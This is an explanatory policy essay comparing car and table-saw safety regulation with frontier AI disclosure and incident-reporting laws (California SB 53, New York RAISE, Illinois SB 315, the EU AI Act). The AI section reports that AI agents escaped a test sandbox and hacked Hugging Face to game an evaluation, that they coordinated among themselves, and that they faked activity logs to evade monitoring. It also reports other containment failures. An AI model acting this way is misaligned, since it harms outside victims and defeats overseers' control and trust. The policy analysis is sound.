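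Expulsion from a trade association is a weak threat. Nash notes that firms can get many of the benefits of an association's lobbying without belonging to it, so an expelled company would lose mainly the right to use the programme's name. In the invented example, an operator gained 10 by skipping the precaution. If it would lose only 5 by losing the name, even certain expulsion won't deter it. If it would lose 1,000 from a shutdown order, a one-in-fifty chance of that order is an expected loss of 20, which is enough to deter it. INPO could rely on persuasion most of the time because the NRC could issue such an order.

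## Design standards for cars and table saws

An American carmaker may not sell a new car that fails a federal safety standard. No equivalent rule covers blade injuries from table saws, although since 2004 one company has sold a saw that stops its blade within a few thousandths of a second of touching a finger. In both markets, a safer design existed long before most manufacturers used it, and manufacturers doubted that customers would pay for it.

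### Ford's 1956 safety campaign

American car executives used to say that safety doesn't sell, and their favourite evidence was Ford's 1956 range, advertised with "Lifeguard" features. The Henry Ford's museum note *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design* lists reinforced door locks, padded dashboards, steering wheels with recessed hubs, and seat belts for an extra $9. The locks mattered because doors often burst open in crashes and passengers fell out.

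Ford's 1956 safety campaign did not increase sales, and many in the industry concluded that safety didn't sell, according to The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*. Later writers called the campaign a disaster that drove customers away. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* finds little evidence of that, since Ford neither gained nor lost sales against Chevrolet in 1956 or the following years. If so, the campaign lost Ford few if any customers to competitors. Ford paid for the parts and advertising without gaining sales, which is a good reason not to repeat the campaign but a much smaller problem than losing customers.

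Even that reading relies heavily on one model year. Car sales fell across the industry in 1956, and Ford soon dropped the campaign, so nobody learned whether buyers would have changed their minds. Seat belts were also clumsy and hard to install, and buyers had no common standard for judging which ones would hold in a crash. Someone who refused a $9 belt may have valued safety but doubted that the belt would work.

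### How a federal standard works

In 1966 Congress stopped leaving car safety to buyers and passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the government set minimum safety standards for every new car sold in the country, including imports. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* had accused carmakers of neglecting safety, and General Motors had unintentionally helped his cause by hiring private detectives to investigate him.

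NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) explains that a vehicle safety standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms. A rule that cars must have "reasonably safe" brakes would not be objective. Standards therefore usually describe a test, such as driving a car into a wall at 30 miles an hour and measuring the forces on a dummy. In 1972 a federal appeals court sent back part of an early airbag rule because the government hadn't specified the dummy precisely enough for different laboratories to get the same result.

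Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA buys some to test. After a single failed test, a company may have to recall every vehicle of that design and repair it for free, as well as pay a fine. This makes cheating less attractive to a carmaker than to a polluter who expects to be fined for only one day's violation.

### Twenty years of resistance to airbags

The US government first proposed requiring airbags or other automatic protection in 1969. Few drivers wore seat belts then, and airbags work without any action by the occupant. General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with airbags as an expensive option in the mid-1970s, then stopped offering them. Successive administrations adopted, suspended and revived a requirement.

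The version of the standard adopted in 1977 let carmakers choose between airbags and seat belts that closed around the occupant automatically. Officials expected airbags in about 60 per cent of new cars. By 1981, manufacturers planned to fit automatic belts in 99 per cent. Most of these would be a cheap type that the owner could unhook once and never use again. NHTSA decided that such belts might save very few lives and repealed the whole requirement.

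The insurer State Farm sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against NHTSA. All nine justices agreed that the agency had failed to explain why, if detachable belts were the problem, it didn't require airbags instead. The Court did not order anyone to install airbags, though it described the carmakers' campaign as "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". It held that an agency needs a reasoned explanation to repeal a safety rule, just as it does to adopt one. That gives some protection to a company that has spent money preparing for a rule that a new administration wants to cancel.

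The following year Elizabeth Dole, the transportation secretary, restored the requirement, but it would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed strong enough seat-belt laws. Carmakers therefore lobbied for belt laws, but too few states passed laws that qualified. Chrysler, whose chairman Lee Iacocca had been a prominent opponent of airbags, began fitting driver airbags as standard and advertising them. In 1991 Congress required airbags for both front seats in all cars by the 1998 model year.

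By then, carmakers may have been willing to install airbags even without the law. Fred Mannering and Clifford Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, estimated what buyers would pay for airbags and found that the amount had risen as people learned more about them. They concluded that demand could justify the spread of airbags in the 1990s without a market failure for the government to correct.

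The mandate may still have been necessary. Buyers can't judge a device that hardly any car has, and the 1984 rule helped put airbags on the road in large numbers. Regulation therefore probably created some of the demand that Mannering and Winston measured. Their finding does suggest that a competitive penalty can be temporary. A company that would have lost sales by offering an expensive, unfamiliar airbag in 1975 could use airbags to attract customers fifteen years later.

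The government's test also did harm. Early airbags had to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30-mile-an-hour crash, so they inflated very forcefully. NHTSA attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008, many of them children's, to airbags inflating in low-speed crashes. In 1997 it changed the test to allow gentler airbags. The mistake affected the whole market because every manufacturer had designed for the same dummy.

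### Lives saved and the price of a car

Charles Kahane of NHTSA estimated in 2015 that safety technology in cars and light trucks had saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, including 27,621 in 2012. For each year, he took the number of people who died and calculated how many more would have died without each device. Lap and shoulder belts, for example, cut the risk of death for someone in the front of a car by about 45 per cent. If 550 belted people died, about 1,000 would have died without belts, so the belts saved about 450.

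The total includes more than the effect of federal rules, though people often quote it as if it measured only that. It counts lives saved by equipment that manufacturers installed before any standard required it. Seat belts account for more than half of the total, but they save only the people who wear them, and state belt laws deserve much of the credit for their use.

NHTSA's engineers estimated the cost of meeting the agency's standards by taking cars apart and pricing the components. In 2004 the agency put this cost at $839 for an average 2001 passenger car, about 4 per cent of the price. Manufacturers can pass most of it on to buyers because every competitor has to spend this money too.

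### Do people drive safer cars less carefully?

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known objection to these standards in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He argued that a driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to avoid one, so he may drive faster or pay less attention. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without the required devices. Peltzman concluded that the standards had produced almost none of this benefit, because drivers took more risks and buyers would have wanted safety improvements anyway. His figures over time suggested that fewer occupants died but more pedestrians did.

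NHTSA estimates the effect of seat belts by comparing belted and unbelted people in the same vehicle. This shows very well how much a belt helps in a crash, but it can't show whether belts lead to more crashes.

Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) tested this by tracking belt use and traffic deaths across American states as belt laws took effect. They found that belts reduced total deaths, though by much less than NHTSA had assumed, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers became more dangerous to others. Winston, Vikram Maheshri and Mannering (2006) got a result closer to Peltzman's for drivers in Washington State. Airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on the chance of a collision or injury, which they took as a sign that drivers had responded to the extra safety by driving faster.

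Drivers may respond more to some devices than to others. A driver can feel the difference antilock brakes make on a wet road and use it to go faster, but he may forget about a seat belt after fastening it. Peltzman's conclusion that the benefits vanish altogether, however, is hard to reconcile with the fall in deaths per 100 million miles driven, from 5.5 in 1966 to about 1.1 in 2012. Better roads, emergency medicine and drink-driving laws contributed, but if riskier driving had fully cancelled the benefits of safer cars, those other factors would have to explain the entire decline.

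### Twenty carmakers and one pledge

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. In March 2016, 20 manufacturers with more than 99 per cent of the US market promised to make it standard. NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, arranged the agreement. Each company agreed to equip at least 95 per cent of its light vehicles by the production year ending in August 2023.

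All 20 automakers fulfilled their pledge to equip light-duty vehicles with automatic emergency braking, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). The companies reported their own percentages of equipped vehicles, but false claims would have been easy to expose because anyone can check whether a new car has the system.

Some signatories would probably have done this anyway. IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) reports that ten had passed 95 per cent by August 2020, three years early, while five were still below half. The slower companies provide better evidence that the pledge had an effect. Stellantis, which makes Jeep and Chrysler cars, went from 43 per cent to more than 95 per cent in a single year (IIHS, *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal*, 2022).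 General Motors went from 73 to 98 per cent in the last year allowed, and Porsche from 70 to 96. Falling prices alone are unlikely to have produced so many jumps just before the deadline.

Safety ratings had already given carmakers some reason to act. Under NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program, buyers can look up how a model performs in government tests and which recommended features it has. But NHTSA observes that electronic stability control and rear-view cameras each reached only about 70 per cent of vehicles while the programme promoted them. The braking pledge did better than ratings had for those features, perhaps because almost every competitor had agreed to the same deadline.

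The automatic braking pledge set an easy test. A system passed if it slowed the car by 10 miles an hour in either of two trials, run at 12 and 25 miles an hour, or by 5 miles an hour in both. So a car that hit the one in front at 15 miles an hour instead of 25 would pass. Most deaths and injuries happen in crashes at higher speeds.

Companies also had until the production year beginning in September 2025 to include their heaviest pickups and vans, which weigh between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds. In 2023 General Motors had fitted the brakes to only 6 per cent of these vehicles, against 78 per cent at Ford and 100 per cent at Nissan. General Motors could leave the brakes off most of them and still meet the 95 per cent target for its whole fleet. The exception was unfortunate because heavy pickups do more harm to whatever they hit.

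IIHS expected the agreement to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025, based on its finding that the technology halves rear-end crashes. Those estimates depend on how quickly carmakers would have adopted the technology without the agreement, which nobody could observe.

### The braking mandate and its moving deadline

In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to make automatic braking compulsory, and the agency issued its standard in 2024. It is far more demanding than the pledge:

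| | Pledge of 2016 | Federal standard of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 95 per cent of each company's output | Every new vehicle up to 10,000 pounds |
| Car ahead | Slow down somewhat at 12 or 25 mph | Avoid any contact in tests at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Avoid any contact, in daylight and in the dark |
| Check | Company's own statement | Company certifies, NHTSA can test and order a recall |
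| Deadline for large companies | August 2023 | September 2029 (NHTSA has proposed 2031) |

NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year. It put the annual cost at $354 million, or about $24 for each of roughly 15 million new vehicles. The cost is low because the agency assumed that most cars would need only better software and that 5 per cent would need an extra radar sensor.

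The case for requiring pedestrian braking is stronger than it was for airbags, because pedestrian braking mostly protects strangers rather than the buyer and their family. For this reason, NHTSA doubted that safety ratings would spread the technology as fast as they had spread braking for cars ahead. More than three-quarters of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, so a system that works only in daylight can't prevent most of them.

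The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider the standard and then went to court in January 2025 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The case has been on hold since February 2025 while the Trump administration reviews the rule. The association says the requirement is practically impossible to meet with available technology and has warned that companies might stop selling some models, according to a Reuters report published by Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

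The test results partly support both sides. NHTSA reported in 2024 that many 2019 and 2020 cars repeatedly avoided hitting the dummy pedestrian or the car ahead. But only 11 per cent of the pedestrian systems that IIHS tested on 2023 models avoided the dummy in every condition, according to Streetsblog USA's *Four things to know about the historic automatic emergency braking rule* (2024). A car that fails one trial is illegal to sell, even if it does well in most of the others.

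Braking too readily is also dangerous. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* reports that NHTSA has been investigating Freightliner trucks since 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with nothing in the road, and that some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. The car standard doesn't cover heavy trucks, but a carmaker that tunes its sensors to catch every pedestrian faces the same problem.

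On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed giving large manufacturers until September 2031 and small ones until September 2032 to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate. The agency is still asking for comments, and the 2029 deadline remains the law until it issues a final rule, though NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes the extension sound settled. NHTSA says that 2025 models still have trouble at high speeds and in low light.

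Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and points out that carmakers already had more than five years. The group adds that 90 per cent of new cars have some form of automatic braking, but this argument is weak because most of those systems were built for an easy test. Its objection to the delay is more persuasive, because if companies expect a deadline to move whenever the industry is late, a company that invests early spends money that its rivals save.

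Once the deadline arrives, a common standard keeps competitors from undercutting such a company. Each manufacturer still has to do the engineering and deal with customers whose cars brake when there is only a shadow ahead.

### A saw that stops when it touches skin

Steve Gass, an American patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented his table-saw brake in 1999. The saw puts a small electrical signal on the blade. Skin conducts electricity much better than dry wood, so a finger touching the blade changes the signal, and within about five milliseconds a spring drives a block of aluminium into the teeth. The user usually gets a nick instead of an amputation, but has to replace the brake cartridge, for roughly $100, and normally the blade too.

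Gass demonstrated the device with hot dogs and from about 2000 offered licences to the big manufacturers for a royalty of around 8 per cent of a saw's wholesale price. Ryobi nearly signed in 2002, but the deal fell through. The companies said that the device was unproven, could go off by mistake in wet wood and would add too much to the price of a cheap saw. Gass and his partners started making saws themselves under the name SawStop. Professional workshops and schools were evidently willing to pay for safety, but hobbyists comparing saws at a few hundred dollars were harder to persuade.

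SawStop alleged in a 2014 lawsuit that its competitors had agreed among themselves not to take a licence, to limit their liability for injuries. American courts often let an injured person argue that a manufacturer should have used a reasonable safer design, and that argument is much easier to win if another company already sells one. The manufacturers denied the allegation. An appeals court let part of the claim go ahead in 2015, without deciding whether it was true.

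If the allegation was right, this was almost the reverse of the two-firm example. A company that adopted the brake alone would have left its rivals worse off in court, so the companies had a common interest in preventing anyone from adopting it first.

In 2010 a Boston jury awarded $1.5 million to Carlos Osorio, a flooring worker who had badly injured his hand on a Ryobi saw without the brake, and an appeals court upheld the award. Dozens of similar claims followed, with mixed results, but they didn't make the brake universal. The expense of fitting it may explain why. If a company sells 200,000 saws a year and the brake adds $100 to the cost of each, fitting it would cost $20 million a year, about as much as losing 13 cases like Osorio's every year.

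### The withdrawn saw rule

In 2003, Gass asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household products, for a compulsory standard. The agency formally began work on October 11, 2011, and proposed a rule in May 2017. The proposal limited the depth of cut to 3.5 millimetres when a test probe standing in for a finger moved into the spinning blade at one metre per second. It let manufacturers choose how to meet that limit.

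The potential benefit was large. Blade contact injures an estimated 54,850 Americans a year, including 4,000 who suffer amputations, at a cost of more than $4 billion, according to the National Consumers League in Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'*. That is about $73,000 per injury. A brake would not prevent every injury, and even a strict rule would take many years to reach most workshops because people keep table saws for decades.

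In August 2025, under new leadership, the agency announced that it was dropping the proposed saw rule along with several others. People had expected the rule to take effect soon (Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*). The agency formally withdrew the proposal on September 29 and stated that any future attempt would have to begin with a new one (CPSC, 2025). Consumer advocates called the decision "politics and cruelty" (ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws, off-road vehicles*).

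State Farm could defend the airbag requirement in court because it was already a final rule when NHTSA repealed it. The table saw proposal had been on the agenda for 14 years without becoming a final rule, so the Consumer Product Safety Commission could abandon it with much less explanation.

### A mandate and a monopoly

CPSC's acting chairman, Peter Feldman, said the agency would not "hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors". He was speaking about all the withdrawn rules, but the phrase fits SawStop, which a German group has owned since 2017. The agency's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* also objects to rules that reduce competition and consumer choice. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, also recommended against the saw standard.

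The best argument against the rule was that it would give the brake's patent holder an advantage over rival saw makers. Suppose a brake costs $60 to make and the patent holder charges rivals a $40 royalty. A mandate would raise rivals' costs by $100 a saw and the patent holder's by only $60, so the patent holder could undercut them by $40 or charge the same price and keep the difference. Rivals can refuse a royalty they think is too high when the brake is optional, but under a mandate they would have to pay it, find another design or leave the market.

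Bosch brought out a competing saw, the Reaxx, that dropped the blade below the table without destroying it. SawStop sued over its patents, and in 2017 the US International Trade Commission barred Bosch from importing the saw. A standard that in theory allowed any technology would have been of little use to a company whose technology SawStop could keep off the market.

SawStop responded in February 2024 by promising to give the public a key patent, due to expire in 2033, once a federal rule took effect. Some of its earliest patents were already expiring. The pledge removed much of the argument that a rule would give SawStop a monopoly, but competitors pointed out that the company held many other patents. It also had a twenty-year lead in making the device work. The agency could have dealt with the monopoly more directly than by dropping the standard. It could have pressed for a broader licence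 covering everything a rival needed to comply, or set the deadline after the main patents expired.

With the patents no longer an obstacle, a common rule requiring brakes would have ended the price disadvantage of fitting one, and no manufacturer could have made its rivals look negligent by fitting one first. The brake would still have raised prices, proportionally most for the cheapest saws. Some careful hobbyists would have paid for protection they didn't want, but saws also injure employees and students who didn't choose which one to buy.

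SawStop had made its promise conditional on a final rule, so the withdrawal also released it from giving up the patent.

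## Disclosure and incident-reporting laws for frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most capable AI models to publish their safety measures and report the most serious incidents to the state. The European Union imposes similar duties. The three states let developers choose their own measures and don't set a safety test that models must pass. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked another company, Hugging Face, and California officials concluded that the state's law did not require a report.

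### What developers must publish

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers frontier developers, which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts extra duties on large ones, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects for the framework, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators and how it controls models that only its own staff can use.

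SB 53 requires each company to follow its own safety framework, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. Each company sets the danger thresholds and picks the safeguards in that framework, and the law sets no minimum level of safety. That gives a company a reason to promise little, much as members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme could set themselves easy targets. A company may also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

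Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report. Smaller developers need to provide little more than a product description, with the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

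Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries stay confidential.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are nearly the same as California's. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls them identical in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, which could make a vague framework harder to defend. Large developers must also register with New York or face a penalty of $1,000 a day, and the state will publish a list of them.

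Illinois passed the third such law, SB 315. The governor signed it on July 6, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), ten days before Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked. The law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but the framework and yearly independent audits don't start until 2028 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

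The EU's AI Act puts safety duties on the few companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk. They can show compliance by following a Code of Practice, though Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may use other methods. A company that signs the Code must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

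### What developers must report

All three states require companies to report a "critical safety incident", and they define it in almost the same words. Any of four events counts:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
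3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Forty separate $30 million hacks would do $1.2 billion in damage, but none would reach the threshold.

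| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Public access | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Reports exempt from records requests; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | 72 hours after the company determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Same exemption; summary from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
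| Illinois SB 315 | Same | 72 hours after the company has facts to reasonably believe that one occurred | State emergency agency and Attorney General | Same exemption; summary by 2029 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and Code | Serious incident | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office | No routine duty to share lessons with other developers | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

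The three states also give companies 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, about any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

California's maximum fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that has only just become a large developer, and a smaller share for companies with more revenue. Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue must also report incidents, but none of the three state laws sets a fine for those that fail to.

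### The Hugging Face breach

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and tools, announced that an automated attacker had broken into its systems and carried out more than 17,000 actions within hours. The company had already detected and stopped the attack. Days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

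OpenAI had been testing internally how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. The models were working as agents, taking many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. They were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment, but got out and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test or learn how OpenAI would score it. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could communicate with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack.

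On August 10, a California legislative committee held a hearing on the hack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

### Why California saw no duty to report

Two of SB 53's four definitions clearly don't fit, because the ones covering model weights and loss of control both require a death or injury, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI had certainly lost control of its agents, but that alone doesn't meet the definition.

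The definition based on catastrophic risk comes closer. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct the law lists. But the harm seems too small to qualify. Stolen data could count, because the law covers intangible property, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't, and no public estimate puts the damage near $1 billion.

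The state's narrower reading is the more natural one, though the wording leaves some room for argument. A lawyer could say that a catastrophic risk "materialises" when the dangerous event happens, even if the damage is small. That reading would still require evidence that this attack could foreseeably have caused a catastrophe.

The definition based on deception is much harder to dismiss because it doesn't require injury or damage. METR, a research nonprofit that investigated the attack, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring.

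SB 53 excludes an evaluation only if it was "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. That is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking and hadn't asked the agents to leave the test environment or falsify their logs. An earlier test of Anthropic's model Mythos fits the exclusion better, because a researcher had challenged the model to break out of an isolated system.

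The state's best remaining argument is that the deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the law doesn't define. Officials could say that cheating on a test isn't evidence that more than 50 people might die. A critic could answer that hundreds of agents had just coordinated an attack on another company without anyone telling them to. Snow didn't identify which condition was missing in the reported remark, and the state's conclusion is open to serious doubt under this definition.

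New York and Illinois have copied the definitions, so the same breach would probably fall below their thresholds too, in which case their shorter reporting deadlines wouldn't apply. New York's new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, which could fix the problem without a new law.

California will find it harder to adapt, although a spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The annual review that the law requires covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It doesn't have to reconsider the definition of a critical safety incident, which didn't cover this incident.

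### The notice to European authorities

OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance research organisation GovAI. California, where OpenAI is based, didn't require such a notice.

The European rules make such a notice more likely because they apply even without a death or a billion dollars in damage. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a hack that reached another company's internal systems plausibly qualifies. OpenAI may also have had other reasons to tell the authorities. The attack was already public, and a spokesperson said the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government bodies.

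The rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, about three weeks after the attack. From that date it can demand information, get access to a model or order a company to recall it. GovAI points out that the European rules still don't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learned. A developer can therefore notify a regulator without helping other developers avoid the same mistake.

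### What the public learned, and from whom

The public heard about the 2026 incidents from the companies involved, their victims, independent researchers, government evaluators and journalists. Mandatory reports did not visibly contribute to these disclosures.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents hack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 16; OpenAI's role followed within days | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
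| Anthropic models enter the systems of three outside organisations | From April | July 30 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | May | September 4 | Reuters |

The Hugging Face attack became public within three days because the victim detected and disclosed it. The other two incidents took months to become public, and SB 53 covered neither of them. OpenAI had not disclosed the German incident before Reuters reported it.

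The AI Incident Database, a public archive built largely from news reports, can't fill this gap because it can only record events that somebody has already revealed. In July, KQED could name only two frontier developers that had disclosed a containment failure, OpenAI and Anthropic. It warned that silence from the others didn't mean they had nothing to disclose, and by early September Meta had announced a containment failure too.

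Most details of the Hugging Face attack come from OpenAI's own account and from a report that the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published in late August. OpenAI chose to let the nonprofits investigate, and it set the terms. They could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to look into how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

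Those terms left out the questions that matter most for judging the company. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew, and when, remains an open question. Under similar terms, investigators of the collision near Reagan National Airport could have described how the two aircraft collided but not why nobody had moved the helicopter route. Members of Congress have since asked OpenAI for key records, with little success.

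### What a deadline would have changed

OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20. If California had treated the breach as a critical safety incident, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on August 4. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 23, and Europe's five-day deadline on July 25. But Hugging Face had announced the breach before July 20, and OpenAI announced its own role before the end of the month. A report to California would have added little, because the law requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use.

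A report about the irregular activity in May could have been far more useful. If OpenAI had known enough by May 31 to believe it had a reportable problem, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on June 3, more than five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and a 15-day deadline on June 15, nearly four weeks before it. Under either deadline, a duty to report warning signs would have given someone time to ask whether OpenAI should continue its tests.

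The same is true of the German website. If OpenAI discovered that incident in May, it would have had to report it by mid-June even under California's slower deadline, about eleven weeks before Reuters published the story. The report would have been confidential, so the public might not have learned of the incident any sooner.

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also favours a company that doesn't monitor its agents, because the deadline never begins if nobody discovers the incident. To close part of this gap, OpenAI called in August for SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Developers would have to look for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. That description fits the Hugging Face attack, and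 the word "could" means it would also cover some near misses. But monitoring only helps outsiders if the company also has to report what it finds.

### Confidential reports and anonymous summaries

In California, the public can't use a records request to get the reports that companies file. The legislature exempted them because they might contain information that threatens public safety or interferes with the response. Secrecy makes sense while a weakness remains open, because publishing it could help attackers, but the exemption has no end date, so a report stays closed even after the developer has fixed the problem. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies after considering the risks.

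From January 1, 2027, the office must also produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Under the state's reading of the law, the first report doesn't have to mention the Hugging Face breach. If no other incident from 2026 reached the threshold, the office could accurately report no incidents for that year, even though AI agents hacked several organisations.

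A summary like this would be hard to use even if it covered more incidents. It will leave out company names, which NHTSA's crash files include, and the details of each case, which aviation's public database keeps. If a developer reads only that two others lost control of a model, it can't learn which safeguard failed.

There are also so few frontier developers that including enough detail to be helpful might reveal which company officials meant, so they will probably leave it out. New York and Illinois give their agencies a little more freedom, because the agencies' annual reports must also include any information they consider relevant to the safety of frontier models. An agency could use that clause to describe incidents below the threshold, including ones that are already public.

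SB 53 also bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they take concerns to the Attorney General or a federal authority. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 gives less protection to an employee worried about a smaller failure that the company didn't have to report.

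### Whether companies behave differently

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and no comparable group of leading American developers is exempt, so researchers cannot yet measure its effect as they did for mine-safety disclosure or restaurant grades. The legislature acknowledged in the law that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, though not all did so consistently. For those companies, the law mainly made an existing promise enforceable.

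The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models came close to certain dangers, according to KQED. SB 53 allows such changes if the companies explain them. It may even encourage them, because a commitment is riskier to keep in place once the state can fine the company for breaking it. Competition could explain the retreat just as well, and the finding doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

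Compliance is also hard to check. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Attorney General Rob Bonta, the only official who can seek fines under the law, has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Even if OpenAI had no duty to report the breach, Bonta could still look at its framework. A large developer's framework has to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If OpenAI didn't maintain the safeguards it promised there, that would be a violation, though enforcement would depend on how specific its promises were.

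*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, is more hopeful about SB 53, which it describes as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before governments decide on stricter rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state checks what they say. The report urges California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Its writers know the subject from different roles, and some now work for Anthropic or for the state office that receives incident reports.

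The checking is the weakest part so far. California's emergency office must review companies' incident reports, but SB 53 does not require it to investigate the incidents or make sure that companies fix the causes. A law meant to gather evidence also loses much of its value if it does not cover the most informative incident of its first year.

### Federal guidance without a duty

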